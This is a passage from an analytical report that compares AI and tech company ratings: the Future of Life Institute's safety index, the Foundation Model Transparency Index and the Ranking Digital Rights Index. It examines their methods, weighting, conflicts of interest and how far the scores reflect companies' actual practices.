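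Over a full year, the letters can also obscure a larger change. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, OpenAI had a C with 2.10 points. It has since gained 0.18 points, six times as much as it lost after the winter, and still has a C. The numbers are therefore more useful than the letters for following companies over time. Small changes in them are best ignored, but xAI's decline from 1.23 to 0.65 over the same year is harder to dismiss.

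The 2026 grades are also getting old. The index started in November 2024 with six companies, and new editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. A Winter 2026 edition would be due about now, but on 2 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's homepage still listed the summer edition. The grades are based on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol before the grades came out.

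### The questionnaire

The institute emailed companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing. The rest cover outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. This edition adds questions about whether outside testers have financial or governance ties to the company, or depend on it for business. The answers are useful because companies rarely publish this information, and testers who want more work from a company have a reason to be lenient.

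Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, and neither did xAI, which had answered in the previous edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that more than half the companies took part, after little or no interest at first, and that "it shows that they care". But Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies also took part in the winter edition, when the index covered only eight, so the share has fallen slightly.

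The four companies that did not answer the institute's questions hold the last four places. Not answering probably lowered their scores, because answers can fill gaps in the public evidence. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers could consider Meta's and Google DeepMind's partly because of what those companies told the institute. But companies with little to report are also less likely to answer, so the ranking alone is not enough to tell how much not answering lowered their scores. Z.ai answered and still finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

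Frank answers can also expose a company to criticism. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing relates to its own staff's use of its models, and it disclosed that some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier, while companies that disclosed nothing on the subject avoided that criticism.

Returning the questionnaire is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, moving from F to A on this one would raise a company's total by 4.0 × 1/10 × 1/6, or about 0.07 points. That is small, but more than twice the drop that removed the plus from OpenAI's grade. The institute publishes the answers, so counting them as disclosure is reasonable. But a company that published the same facts on its own website instead would not get the credit, which suggests that the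 indicator partly measures cooperation with the institute.

The institute also needs to attribute answers to the right company. Its sheet on incidents lists answers about emergency drills under Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return the questionnaire. The answers may be Z.ai's, since the institute praises Z.ai's incident response elsewhere. An expert who relied on that sheet could have credited Alibaba Cloud with another company's work.

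### Grading companies on their views

Another information-sharing indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The institute organised the statement and campaigns on the issue, so it is grading companies partly on whether they support its own cause. Two related indicators cover whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and what position the company takes on safety laws.

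There is a reasonable case for grading a company's opinions and lobbying, because a company whose leaders think catastrophic risk is a fantasy will probably spend little on preventing it. Its lobbying may also weaken rules that would apply to its competitors, which would affect safety beyond its own models.

But a company could prepare carefully for dangerous models and still refuse to sign because it thinks a ban would be unenforceable or would let less careful rivals take the lead. Its refusal would then be poor evidence about how it manages risk. The indicator also fits poorly under information sharing. A company that published a detailed argument against the ban would share more information than one that signed without comment, yet it would presumably get a lower grade in that category.

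This objection is much stronger for the statement than for lobbying, which is a company action with consequences. The institute could easily report who has signed the statement without grading companies on it. Readers who disagree with the indicator can't remove it from the grade, because reviewers give one letter for the whole domain.

The wider worry is that an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, runs the index. Axios points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. One of them, the Montreal professor David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the results. To address concerns about fairness, the institute chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts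 of interest, and leaves the grades to them. But it still picks the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. A panel with at least one sceptic of catastrophic risk would be more convincing.

Readers can partly test how much the institute's priorities affect the results by using the published scores to estimate each company's total with a domain left out. This is possible because each letter marks the bottom of a known range. Leaving out existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's mission, would raise Anthropic's total to about 2.9 (B-) and OpenAI's to at least 2.4 (C+). The order of the nine companies would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. The same is true if information sharing and all the indicators about opinions are left out instead.

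So the choice of domains affects how bad the industry looks more than it affects which companies rank highest. The test can't rule out that the reviewers' outlook also influenced their grades in the other domains. There is at least no sign that they favoured a past supporter. The American Bazaar reports that Elon Musk backed the institute early on, and his company xAI got an F.

### Mistral's objection

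Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so customers can download, adapt and run them on their own computers. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach. In its view, businesses that use open models can build in the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. It also sees a danger in letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

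The objection is partly right. One indicator under current harms covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Anyone who has a model's weights can do this without the company's involvement, and no company that publishes weights has shown the institute an effective defence. But another indicator in the same domain favours open models, because customers who run a model themselves don't have to send their data to anyone. If all domains count equally, as do the indicators within each domain, an A for protecting safeguards would add at most 4.0 × 1/9 × 1/6, or 0.07 points, to Mistral's total, which would then be 0.40 and still the lowest.

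Mistral's benchmark results are a bigger problem. Mistral Large 3 scored 40% on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that laws or company policies forbid. The other seven models with results scored between 77% and 94%. The highest-scoring model came from Z.ai, which also publishes the weights of its frontier models, so a developer can publish weights and still score well.

Mistral's customers can add their own filters, and in August 2026 Mistral released one for them, a small open model called Shieldstral that classifies content as safe or unsafe. A filter helps a bank that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person will leave the filter off. A developer also can't recall weights once people have copied them, so testing before release is more important for open models than for closed ones.

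Most of what Mistral lacks has little to do with open weights. It could publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, adopt a public whistleblowing policy or answer the questionnaire. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* quotes Tegmark as saying that the institute contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral got an F for safety frameworks, but it has signed the EU's code of practice, so regulators may have a framework that the public can't see.

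Mistral's point about concentrated power deserves more attention than it gets in the index. The Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the harms that its benchmarks do not capture. Mistral is an imperfect advocate of openness, though. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares how open AI models are, titled its assessment of the Mistral 3 family "A Heavyweight Model, Lightweight on Openness".

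Part of the dispute is about beliefs. Reviewers criticised Mistral for consistently playing down frontier risk. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has not softened his position, and told CNBC in September that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' negligence and that Mistral wouldn't slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He may be wrong, but a grade that falls because of his opinions gives customers little information about Mistral's models. The 40% on AIR-Bench is more useful to them, and Mistral could improve it without closing its models or changing its views on superintelligence.

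## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: counting what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, gives a company one point for each of 100 facts it discloses about its foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses). It gives no credit for the company's opinions or the quality of its safety work. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the 13 companies averaged 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the drop in the average comes from a change in which companies the team scored, though the team presents it as a decline in the industry's transparency.

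### What earns a point

The indicators fall into three domains. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and how the company releases it. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

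Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a report on each company with the scoring rules next to the answers. Five indicators from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* show what a company has to do for a point:

- **Data laborer practices.** For each of its five largest sources of new human-made data, the company states what the workers earn, names any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and describes any labour protections. It also gets the point for stating that it doesn't know.
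- **Risk thresholds.** The company names the harmful outcomes it scores, explains roughly how it calculates the scores, and states what result would make it block, delay or change a release. Stating that it has no explicit thresholds also earns the point.
- **Safe harbor.** The company explains whether it has promised not to take legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. "We have no such policy" is enough.
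- **Misuse incident reporting protocol.** The company explains how to report that someone has used the model to cause real harm, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it publishes the outcome.
- **Feedback mechanisms.** The company explains how users can send feedback and summarises the main kinds it receives.

The last two come closest to covering people harmed by a model, but neither requires the company to offer them anything. None of the 100 indicators covers compensation or other redress. Earlier editions had indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals. In 2025 the team replaced them with indicators on how often companies enforce their usage rules and how the rules vary by region.

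Every indicator counts equally, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators the team gives it. Computing power has nine and whistleblower protection has one. A company can also earn several points by disclosing a single fact. IBM earned the points for the sources of new human-made data, the instructions to workers and the workers' conditions by stating that it had acquired no such data. It earned five more by stating that it has no figures on various aspects of how customers use its models.

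### Who writes the report

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 developers and asked them to report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Cohere, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company told the team it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team wrote the reports itself for six companies it considered too important to leave out.

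The seven companies had four weeks to write their reports, or up to six weeks if they asked for more time. For the other six companies, researchers searched websites, model documentation, papers and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search the same sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found.

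Two members of the team scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. This is good agreement for such a long list, but it leaves about ten disputed points per company, so the gap between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 means little. Some of the points they agreed on are also debatable. For example, the safe harbor rule is meant to cover research on AI flaws as well as software vulnerabilities, but IBM got the point with an answer that mentions only "security flaws or vulnerabilities".

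Every company then saw its draft scores and could dispute them or publish more. Wan and colleagues report that this raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Of the six companies that hadn't written a report, they name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as taking part at this stage, and those two scored highest of the six.

The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. The method probably accounts for some of the gap. A company can publish new information in its report, but researchers can only find what is already public, which rarely includes details such as an organisation chart. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored.

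The companies that declined may also be more secretive. To test this, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators where the evidence has to be public anyway, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. But every company got two of those points, for publishing its terms of use and a log of changes. On the remaining four indicators, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, or 65% and 38%, a gap nearly as wide as the one on the whole index. This suggests that the companies that declined do publish less, though four indicators are too few to show how much less.

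Anthropic outscored Google and Amazon even though they wrote their own reports and it did not, so the difference in method is unlikely to explain its lead. The gap between xAI and OpenAI is harder to interpret, because OpenAI wrote its own report and xAI did not.

Kevin Klyman, the paper's second author, took a job at Google, one of the rated companies, in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalised all the scores by then, Klyman did no further work on the project, and co-author Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. These are sensible steps, and Google's score is close to the average. However, the paper doesn't say whether Klyman scored Google or when he began discussing the job, and the main scoring took place only a few months earlier. The Stanford centre that houses the index also has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, which the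 team discloses. The team publishes each answer with its score and the reason for it, so readers can check IBM's points one by one.

### The 2025 results

| Company | Score | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report | Main customers | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | Businesses | Open |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | Businesses | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company | Businesses | Open |
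| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team | Both | Closed |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | Both | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | Businesses | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | Both | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team | Both | Open |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | Consumers | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team | Both | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team | Both | Closed |
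| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team | Consumers | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team | Both | Closed |

One passage of the paper gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with the published average. The last column refers only to the model that the team scored for each company, so Mistral counts as closed.

Companies disclose least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points on the five indicators for its size, languages, subject matter, accessibility and replicability. They earned 25% on how much people use the models and for what, 26% on computing power, and 29% on who uses the models and in which products. Ten of the 13 companies publish nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Only IBM and Writer, which makes models for businesses, state what their models cost to build. IBM puts the cost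 of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million.

Safety information is also patchy. Twelve companies publish tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. No company reports how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses, so all the published results are harder to trust, because a model may have seen the answers during training. Companies score much higher for disclosing their rules for users and the details of a model's release, earning 69% of the points.

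Developers are secretive about data and computing power partly because they face copyright lawsuits over training data and don't want competitors to copy their methods. Google told the team that knowing how much computing power it used, along with facts about a model's design, could help others reverse-engineer the model. Wan and colleagues accept that these pressures exist but conclude that company choice matters more, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points under the same conditions.

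IBM's result shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could do so with as little harm to its business. Granite 3 8B is a small, cheap model, so competitors would learn less from how it was built than from how Google builds its models. IBM also reports that it removes data from sites known for pirated material, which should make it less worried about lawsuits. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power.

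Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. The five companies scored on open models averaged 50 points and the other eight averaged 35, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below the overall average.

### Selling to businesses and to consumers

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. The team counted a company as serving both if it had a mobile app on Google's store and its own programming interface for developers. A company with only the app counted as consumer, and one with only the interface counted as business.

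Wan and colleagues attribute this to businesses demanding more information. A bank that builds a model into its own product shares the model's risks, so it wants to know where the data came from and how the developer tested the model. Someone who wants help with an email has little use for these details. IBM treats openness as a selling point. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the researcher Heiko Ludwig describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". IBM also advertises its place in the index on a product page, *Granite trust, safety and security*.

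The gap is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports and most of the others did not. Among companies that wrote reports, the four averaged 68 while Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36, which is still a large difference.

Selection is a more serious problem. Cohere, which also sells to businesses, declined to take part, and one company told the team that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that focus on business customers. The team didn't write reports for any such firm, so secretive companies that sell only to businesses dropped out, while those that sell to consumers could still appear in the results with low scores. Amazon, the largest of the four, scored slightly below Google. The evidence that business customers encourage disclosure comes mostly from three willing participants, though the idea is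 plausible.

### How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is real

In its announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team asks readers to keep the change in indicators in mind when comparing the two averages. The set of companies also changed, and the effect of that change on the average is easier to calculate.

Nine companies were in both editions. Their scores fell by between 5 and 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. The 2024 average was higher than 55 because the five companies that later dropped out had scored above the rest. The 2025 average is lower than 49 because the four newcomers averaged only 21.5. The headline fall of 17 points therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

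| Source of the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Five companies left the index | 3 |
| The nine remaining companies scored lower | 6 |
| Four low-scoring companies joined | 8.5 |

About two thirds of the fall did not come from any company disclosing less. The remaining 6 points depend heavily on Mistral, whose score fell by 37. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own reports, but in 2025 the team wrote Mistral's and Anthropic's. The scores of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than two points on average.

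Five of the seven companies scored lower, Meta by 29 points, but large gains by IBM and Writer nearly cancelled out these losses in the average. The typical company's score fell by much less than 17 points.

The indicators changed even more than the companies. The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first edition in 2023, but the next edition kept only nine of them unchanged. Another 36 are old indicators that the team reworded, split or merged, and 55 are new. Nine indicators can change a total by at most nine points, so most of Meta's and Mistral's losses must come from indicators that are new or different. Wan and colleagues give examples of what companies stopped disclosing, but they don't report how the nine companies scored on the nine unchanged indicators, although they have the data and this would be the fairest test of a decline.

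Some of the new rules are stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The indicator on training data size in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) required the size of the data behind the model, while the new one excludes data that a company acquired but didn't use. Other rules are easier to meet. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources, and they often get a point for explaining that a supplier holds the information or that a contract forbids them to share it. The new rules could raise or lower scores overall, and the effect probably differs between companies.

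Even so, some companies clearly disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data and the energy use and emissions from training. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's case is more ambiguous, because the team's example of its decline is a switch from an open model, Mistral 7B, to a closed one, Medium 3. The evidence supports the claim that several prominent developers have become more secretive about their main models, but it does not establish a 17-point decline across the industry.

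The earlier rise in the average, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, is just as hard to interpret, because in 2024 the team began asking companies for reports instead of relying only on what it could find.

A new edition with the 2025 indicators would allow a cleaner comparison, but none had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues' paper on the December 2025 edition appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so some citations carry that year. That edition's scores are for models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. The next edition should also show whether the EU's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data has made a difference, as the team expects.

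### Full marks for a bad practice

A company can score well by describing poor conduct clearly. The index's sample answer on data workers describes a supplier that pays people in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month. The answer would earn the same point if the wage were half or double that. A company that does nothing to prevent theft of its model's weights also gets a point if it says so.

IBM discloses in its report that it gives two outside organisations early access to its models so that they can rank them on public leaderboards. The organisations send the results to IBM privately, and IBM can then decide not to publish them. A company with this option can hide its bad results and show only the good ones, which makes the public rankings less reliable. IBM got the point because it explained the arrangement fully.

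Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic has wellbeing standards for suppliers of crowd workers. The scorers acknowledged that Anthropic provides significant information on labour protections, but gave it no point for data laborer practices because it doesn't disclose pay. IBM got the point because it acquired no new human-made data. But IBM also licenses data from a company it calls Scale, and the scoring notes give Scale AI as an example of a source of human-made data. If workers produced the data IBM licensed, IBM's score doesn't show how they were treated.

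There is a good argument for rewarding frank admissions, because otherwise a company without a safe harbor policy would have no reason to say so, and its zero would be as ambiguous as those in other ratings. An admission also gives researchers, customers and lawmakers something to act on. But because admissions earn points, the total is a poor guide to how responsibly a company behaves.

The team also accepts only a company's own statements as evidence and excludes news reports, partly because the company may not have confirmed them. This keeps the scoring consistent, but a false statement could earn a point even if journalists had already contradicted it.

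For most purposes, the individual answers are more useful than the total. For example, IBM requires a model to average at least 0.8 on AttaQ, a safety test IBM published, before releasing it. The index gives IBM one point for disclosing this rule, whether or not 0.8 is safe enough. A customer who reads the answer can look up the test, see that Granite 3.0 scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on the test's seven categories of harm, and decide whether such a narrow margin is acceptable.

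## Ranking Digital Rights: scoring technology companies on human rights

Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Ranking Digital Rights Index scores only what companies publish. But a company seldom gets credit for admitting that it lacks a safeguard, because the researchers compare its policies with a United Nations standard of conduct. The standard concerns harm to people's rights, for example through censorship, surveillance and discrimination. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft had the highest score of 14 large technology companies, at 50%. The ranking omits OpenAI, Anthropic and several other frontier developers.

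### The UN Guiding Principles

In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, and companies have a responsibility to respect them. A company should avoid harming people's rights and help remedy any harm it causes or contributes to, wherever it operates and even if local law requires less.

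To meet the responsibility, a company needs a public commitment, a way for people to complain and get a remedy, and human rights due diligence. Due diligence is a continuing process in which the company assesses how its business harms or could harm people's rights, acts on its findings to prevent harm, checks whether the action worked, and tells the public what it has done. Unlike ordinary risk management, which deals with risks to the company, it deals with harm the company could do to others.

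Suppose a social network uses software to remove hate speech, and its staff find that the software deletes harmless posts far more often in Burmese than in English. They would talk to Burmese-speaking users, retrain the software or hire reviewers, measure the error rate again, and publish the results. Users whose posts were deleted could appeal. A safety framework would not cover this problem, because it deals only with catastrophic risks.

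Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* lists 58 indicators in three categories. Governance follows the UN Principles most closely, with indicators on commitments, oversight by senior managers, staff training, impact assessments, consultation and remedies. Freedom of expression covers a company's rules on content, how it enforces them and how it handles government demands to remove posts. Privacy covers what data a company collects about users, who it shares the data with, how long it keeps it and how well it protects it.

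### From 300 questions to one score

Each indicator consists of several questions, called elements. The 2025 edition covers more than 300 aspects of company policy, according to Ranking Digital Rights' press release *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Full disclosure on an element scores 100, partial disclosure 50, and no disclosure 0. The calculation excludes elements that don't apply to a company.

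Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020) lists eight elements for the indicator on impact assessments for algorithms. Researchers check whether the company assesses risks to freedom of expression, risks to privacy and risks of discrimination. They also check whether it investigates further when it finds a concern, whether senior executives or the board consider the results, and whether it repeats the assessments on a regular schedule. The last two elements cover whether an outside body assures the assessments and whether that body is accredited.

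If a company clearly states that it assesses privacy risks, mentions discrimination vaguely and publishes nothing else on the subject, its score is:

(100 + 50 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 18.75

A company can get full marks on this indicator without publishing any findings, because the project understandably accepts that they may be sensitive. A careful study and a superficial one can therefore earn the same score. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental effects, has since applied stricter criteria to AI assessments. It found that only one, a study Microsoft commissioned on technology it licenses to law enforcement, came close to meeting them.

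The 2025 edition covers 14 companies and 43 of their services, including WhatsApp, WeChat and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Ranking Digital Rights scores each service separately on freedom of expression and privacy, then averages the results. The governance score is based on the policies of both the parent company and its services.

Averaging scores across a company's services can change how companies rank. YouTube scored higher than TikTok for freedom of expression, but YouTube's owner, Alphabet, scored lower than TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in the same category. Alphabet's score averages YouTube with services about which the company publishes far less, while TikTok appears to be ByteDance's only service in the index. The average also ignores how many people use each service, so an email service with few users can count as much as a social network with billions.

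The total is the average of all the indicators, so a category with more indicators counts for more. Two of the 58 apply only to telecommunications companies, which leaves a digital platform with up to 11 on governance, 22 on freedom of expression and 23 on privacy. Governance therefore makes up only about 20% of the total. Microsoft's results for 2022, as Ranking Digital Rights published them, fit this pattern. It scored 65% for governance, 42% for freedom of expression and 49% for privacy, which gives:

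(11 × 65 + 22 × 42 + 23 × 49) / 56 = 49.4

Microsoft's published total was 50%, and the small difference could come from rounding or from indicators that didn't apply to the company. Equal weights for the three categories would have given it 52%. Under the actual weighting, a company that gains ten points in governance adds only about two points to its total.

A second team checks every assessment, and companies can comment on their draft results. But the researchers change a score only if the company points to a public document. This rule avoids the advantage that the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire gives to companies that cooperate.

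### The 2025 results

The sustainable finance library Altiorem gives the totals in Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*:

| Company | Home country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | 50% |
| Alphabet | United States | 49% |
| Meta | United States | 47% |
| Apple | United States | 44% |
| Kakao | South Korea | 44% |
| ByteDance | China | 43% |
| X | United States | 40% |
| Yandex | Russia | 37% |
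| Alibaba | China | 33% |
| Baidu | China | 33% |
| Tencent | China | 30% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 28% |
| Amazon | United States | 27% |
| VK | Russia | 27% |

The project used the same indicators in 2022, so its two editions are fairly comparable. Ten of the 13 companies in both editions improved, many only slightly, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025). Amazon, Yandex, Kakao and Meta each gained about one point.

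A company's total score can stay the same while its category scores change. Ranking Digital Rights gave Microsoft 50% overall in both 2022 and 2025, but lowered its governance score by six points, to 59%. Small gains in other categories made up for the loss, partly because governance has so few indicators.

X fell from first place to seventh. As Twitter, it had scored 56% shortly before Elon Musk bought it, according to Government Technology. After rescoring a few of the 2022 answers for consistency, Ranking Digital Rights calculated that the company's score fell by 14.62 points, the largest drop in the index's history. X had eliminated its human rights team and stopped disclosing who oversees human rights in the company. It also published much less about the content it restricts and released no data on government requests for user information.

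Part of the fall is due to timing. X published a transparency report in September 2024, but the researchers considered only policies and reports available by August. With that report, X would probably have regained some points, though not those it lost on governance. X had also taken down many of Twitter's old transparency reports, so late publication clearly doesn't explain the whole decline.

The press release says that no company scored above 50% "for the third time in a row", which can't be right if Twitter scored 56% in 2022. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) makes a similar claim only about the indicators on targeted advertising, and the press release may have misstated that claim.

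Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved most, mainly in governance. Alibaba pledged to respect human rights, set up senior oversight of privacy and introduced a whistleblowing programme. Baidu, whose total score rose by 4.43 points, described three levels of oversight for social and environmental issues and said it works with outside experts on regular human rights impact assessments. All three disclosed that they assess how government rules affect users' privacy and freedom of expression.

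Ranking Digital Rights attributes these gains largely to China's regulatory crackdown on technology companies and to pressure from international investors. The gains are real improvements in disclosure, but none of the three companies discloses anything about government demands to remove content, restrict accounts or hand over user data, which is probably the information Chinese users need most. A company can describe in some detail how it assesses the effects of state censorship without revealing how often it takes part in it.

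### What companies disclose about algorithms

In 2020 the project added indicators on targeted advertising and on algorithmic systems, such as the software that ranks a news feed or recommends videos. The main requirements on algorithmic systems are:

| Subject | What earns credit |
|---|---|
| Commitment | An explicit promise to respect human rights when developing and using algorithms |
| Impact assessment | Regular assessments of the risks to privacy, expression and equal treatment |
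| Policies on use | A clear, accessible policy on how the company uses algorithms, and direct notice of changes |
| Policies on development | The same for how the company builds and tests them |
| Explanation | How the company ranks or recommends content, and which variables matter |
| Users' control | Options to adjust recommendations, and to decide whether the company may use their data to develop algorithms |

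Six whole indicators and a few further elements cover these subjects, and together they make up roughly 12% of a platform's total score if all of them apply. Many companies' scores fell when the project added the indicators on algorithms and advertising. Microsoft's total, for example, dropped from 62% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, so changes in its score over the decade partly reflect a harder test.

Companies still do poorly on algorithms. *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out*, by the project's research lead, Ndiwalana, reports that fewer than half of the 14 companies conduct human rights impact assessments of their algorithmic systems, as in 2020 and 2022. Microsoft did worse than before because the researchers found no disclosure in 2025 on whether it assesses its algorithms for discrimination. Meta made some progress on assessing risks to freedom of expression,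 and it now explains in more detail how Facebook and Instagram rank content.

Only Samsung made an explicit and clear commitment to human rights in both developing and using algorithms, but it came twelfth overall. The recommendations that Access Now drew from the index suggest that Samsung has done little to act on this commitment. Access Now asked it to show evidence of basic human rights due diligence beyond a review of privacy risks. It also recommended that four other companies, including Microsoft and Alphabet, the two highest scorers, carry out impact assessments of their algorithms. Access Now asked all 14 companies to respond to its recommendations, but only Meta and Microsoft had done so by 20 October 2025.

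A company can also be open about its algorithms while giving users little control over how their data trains them. Of the four voice assistants in the index, Alibaba's AliGenie scored highest for algorithmic transparency, while Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri tied for last. Yet Ndiwalana reports that only Amazon and Apple let users control how their data is used to train the assistants' algorithms. AliGenie uses this data by default and offers no way to opt out. Alibaba explained its algorithms after China began requiring companies to file information about them with the government in 2022. A customer who cares mainly about keeping recordings out of training would do better with Alexa or Siri, despite their lower transparency scores.

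Amazon's and Apple's controls also contradict the press release's claim that companies train AI on users' data "with no way for users to opt out". The claim is true of AliGenie but not of the whole industry. Most social media companies don't disclose whether users can opt out. TikTok was the only social media service to state clearly that it uses people's data to develop its algorithms by default. Under the 2020 wording, companies get credit for a clear answer either way, so TikTok could earn points for admitting a practice the project opposes.

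### Published policies and large platforms

A high score is evidence of good policies, and only indirect evidence that the company follows them. Microsoft's case shows how much policy and practice can differ. Shareholders quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *59 Microsoft shareholders publish powerful exempt solicitation* argue that the company's due diligence missed serious risks in how customers used its cloud and AI products. They say that an early review found no breach of Microsoft's rules, and that the company acted only after persistent media reports and protests by employees and the public. But Access Now praised Microsoft for publishing and acting on findings about the use of its technology in Gaza and the West Bank, which it called a first for the sector. Both may be right, since due diligence that starts only after a scandal can still be worth doing.

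The researchers also deduct points when a law prevents a company from disclosing something, such as the exact number of government demands. This makes sense from a user's point of view, because secret surveillance does the same harm whether or not the company was free to reveal it. The project also hopes the lost points will encourage companies to lobby for better laws. But these deductions make the score a poor measure of a company's own effort, and low marks for Chinese and Russian companies may partly reflect their governments' restrictions.

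Another limitation is that the researchers score the policies that apply in a company's home market. For Meta, they read the privacy policy for users in the United States, although European users may have different rights. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) describes such differences in how LinkedIn uses people's profiles and posts to train AI. It also found that large technology companies collected more data for AI training during 2025, after the index's cut-off date. The index's results describe policies that are more than two years old, so a customer who wants to know about AI training would need to read the current terms.

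Newer documents could also raise some scores. In 2025 the researchers criticised Microsoft for not updating its report on its main human rights issues since 2017. Microsoft's 2025 *Human Rights Transparency Report* refers to a recent company-wide human rights assessment that made responsible AI one of five priorities.

The choice of companies is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in frontier AI. The project chooses companies with very many users, wide geographic reach and services that matter for expression and privacy. These criteria made sense for social networks and search engines, but they have left out OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. ChatGPT now easily has enough users to meet the first criterion. X is in the index for its social network, not for xAI's Grok models.

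Even for the developers it includes, the index has little information about general-purpose models. The four assistants it covers are Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and AliGenie, and it leaves out newer chatbots such as Gemini. The indicators on ranking and recommendations fit a news feed better than a model that writes its own answers. The privacy indicators mostly concern a company's users rather than people whose writing or photographs a developer has scraped from the web. No indicator measures whether a chatbot invents damaging claims about a real person. Alphabet's 49% is therefore weak evidence about how Gemini affects people's rights.

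### Generative AI and independence

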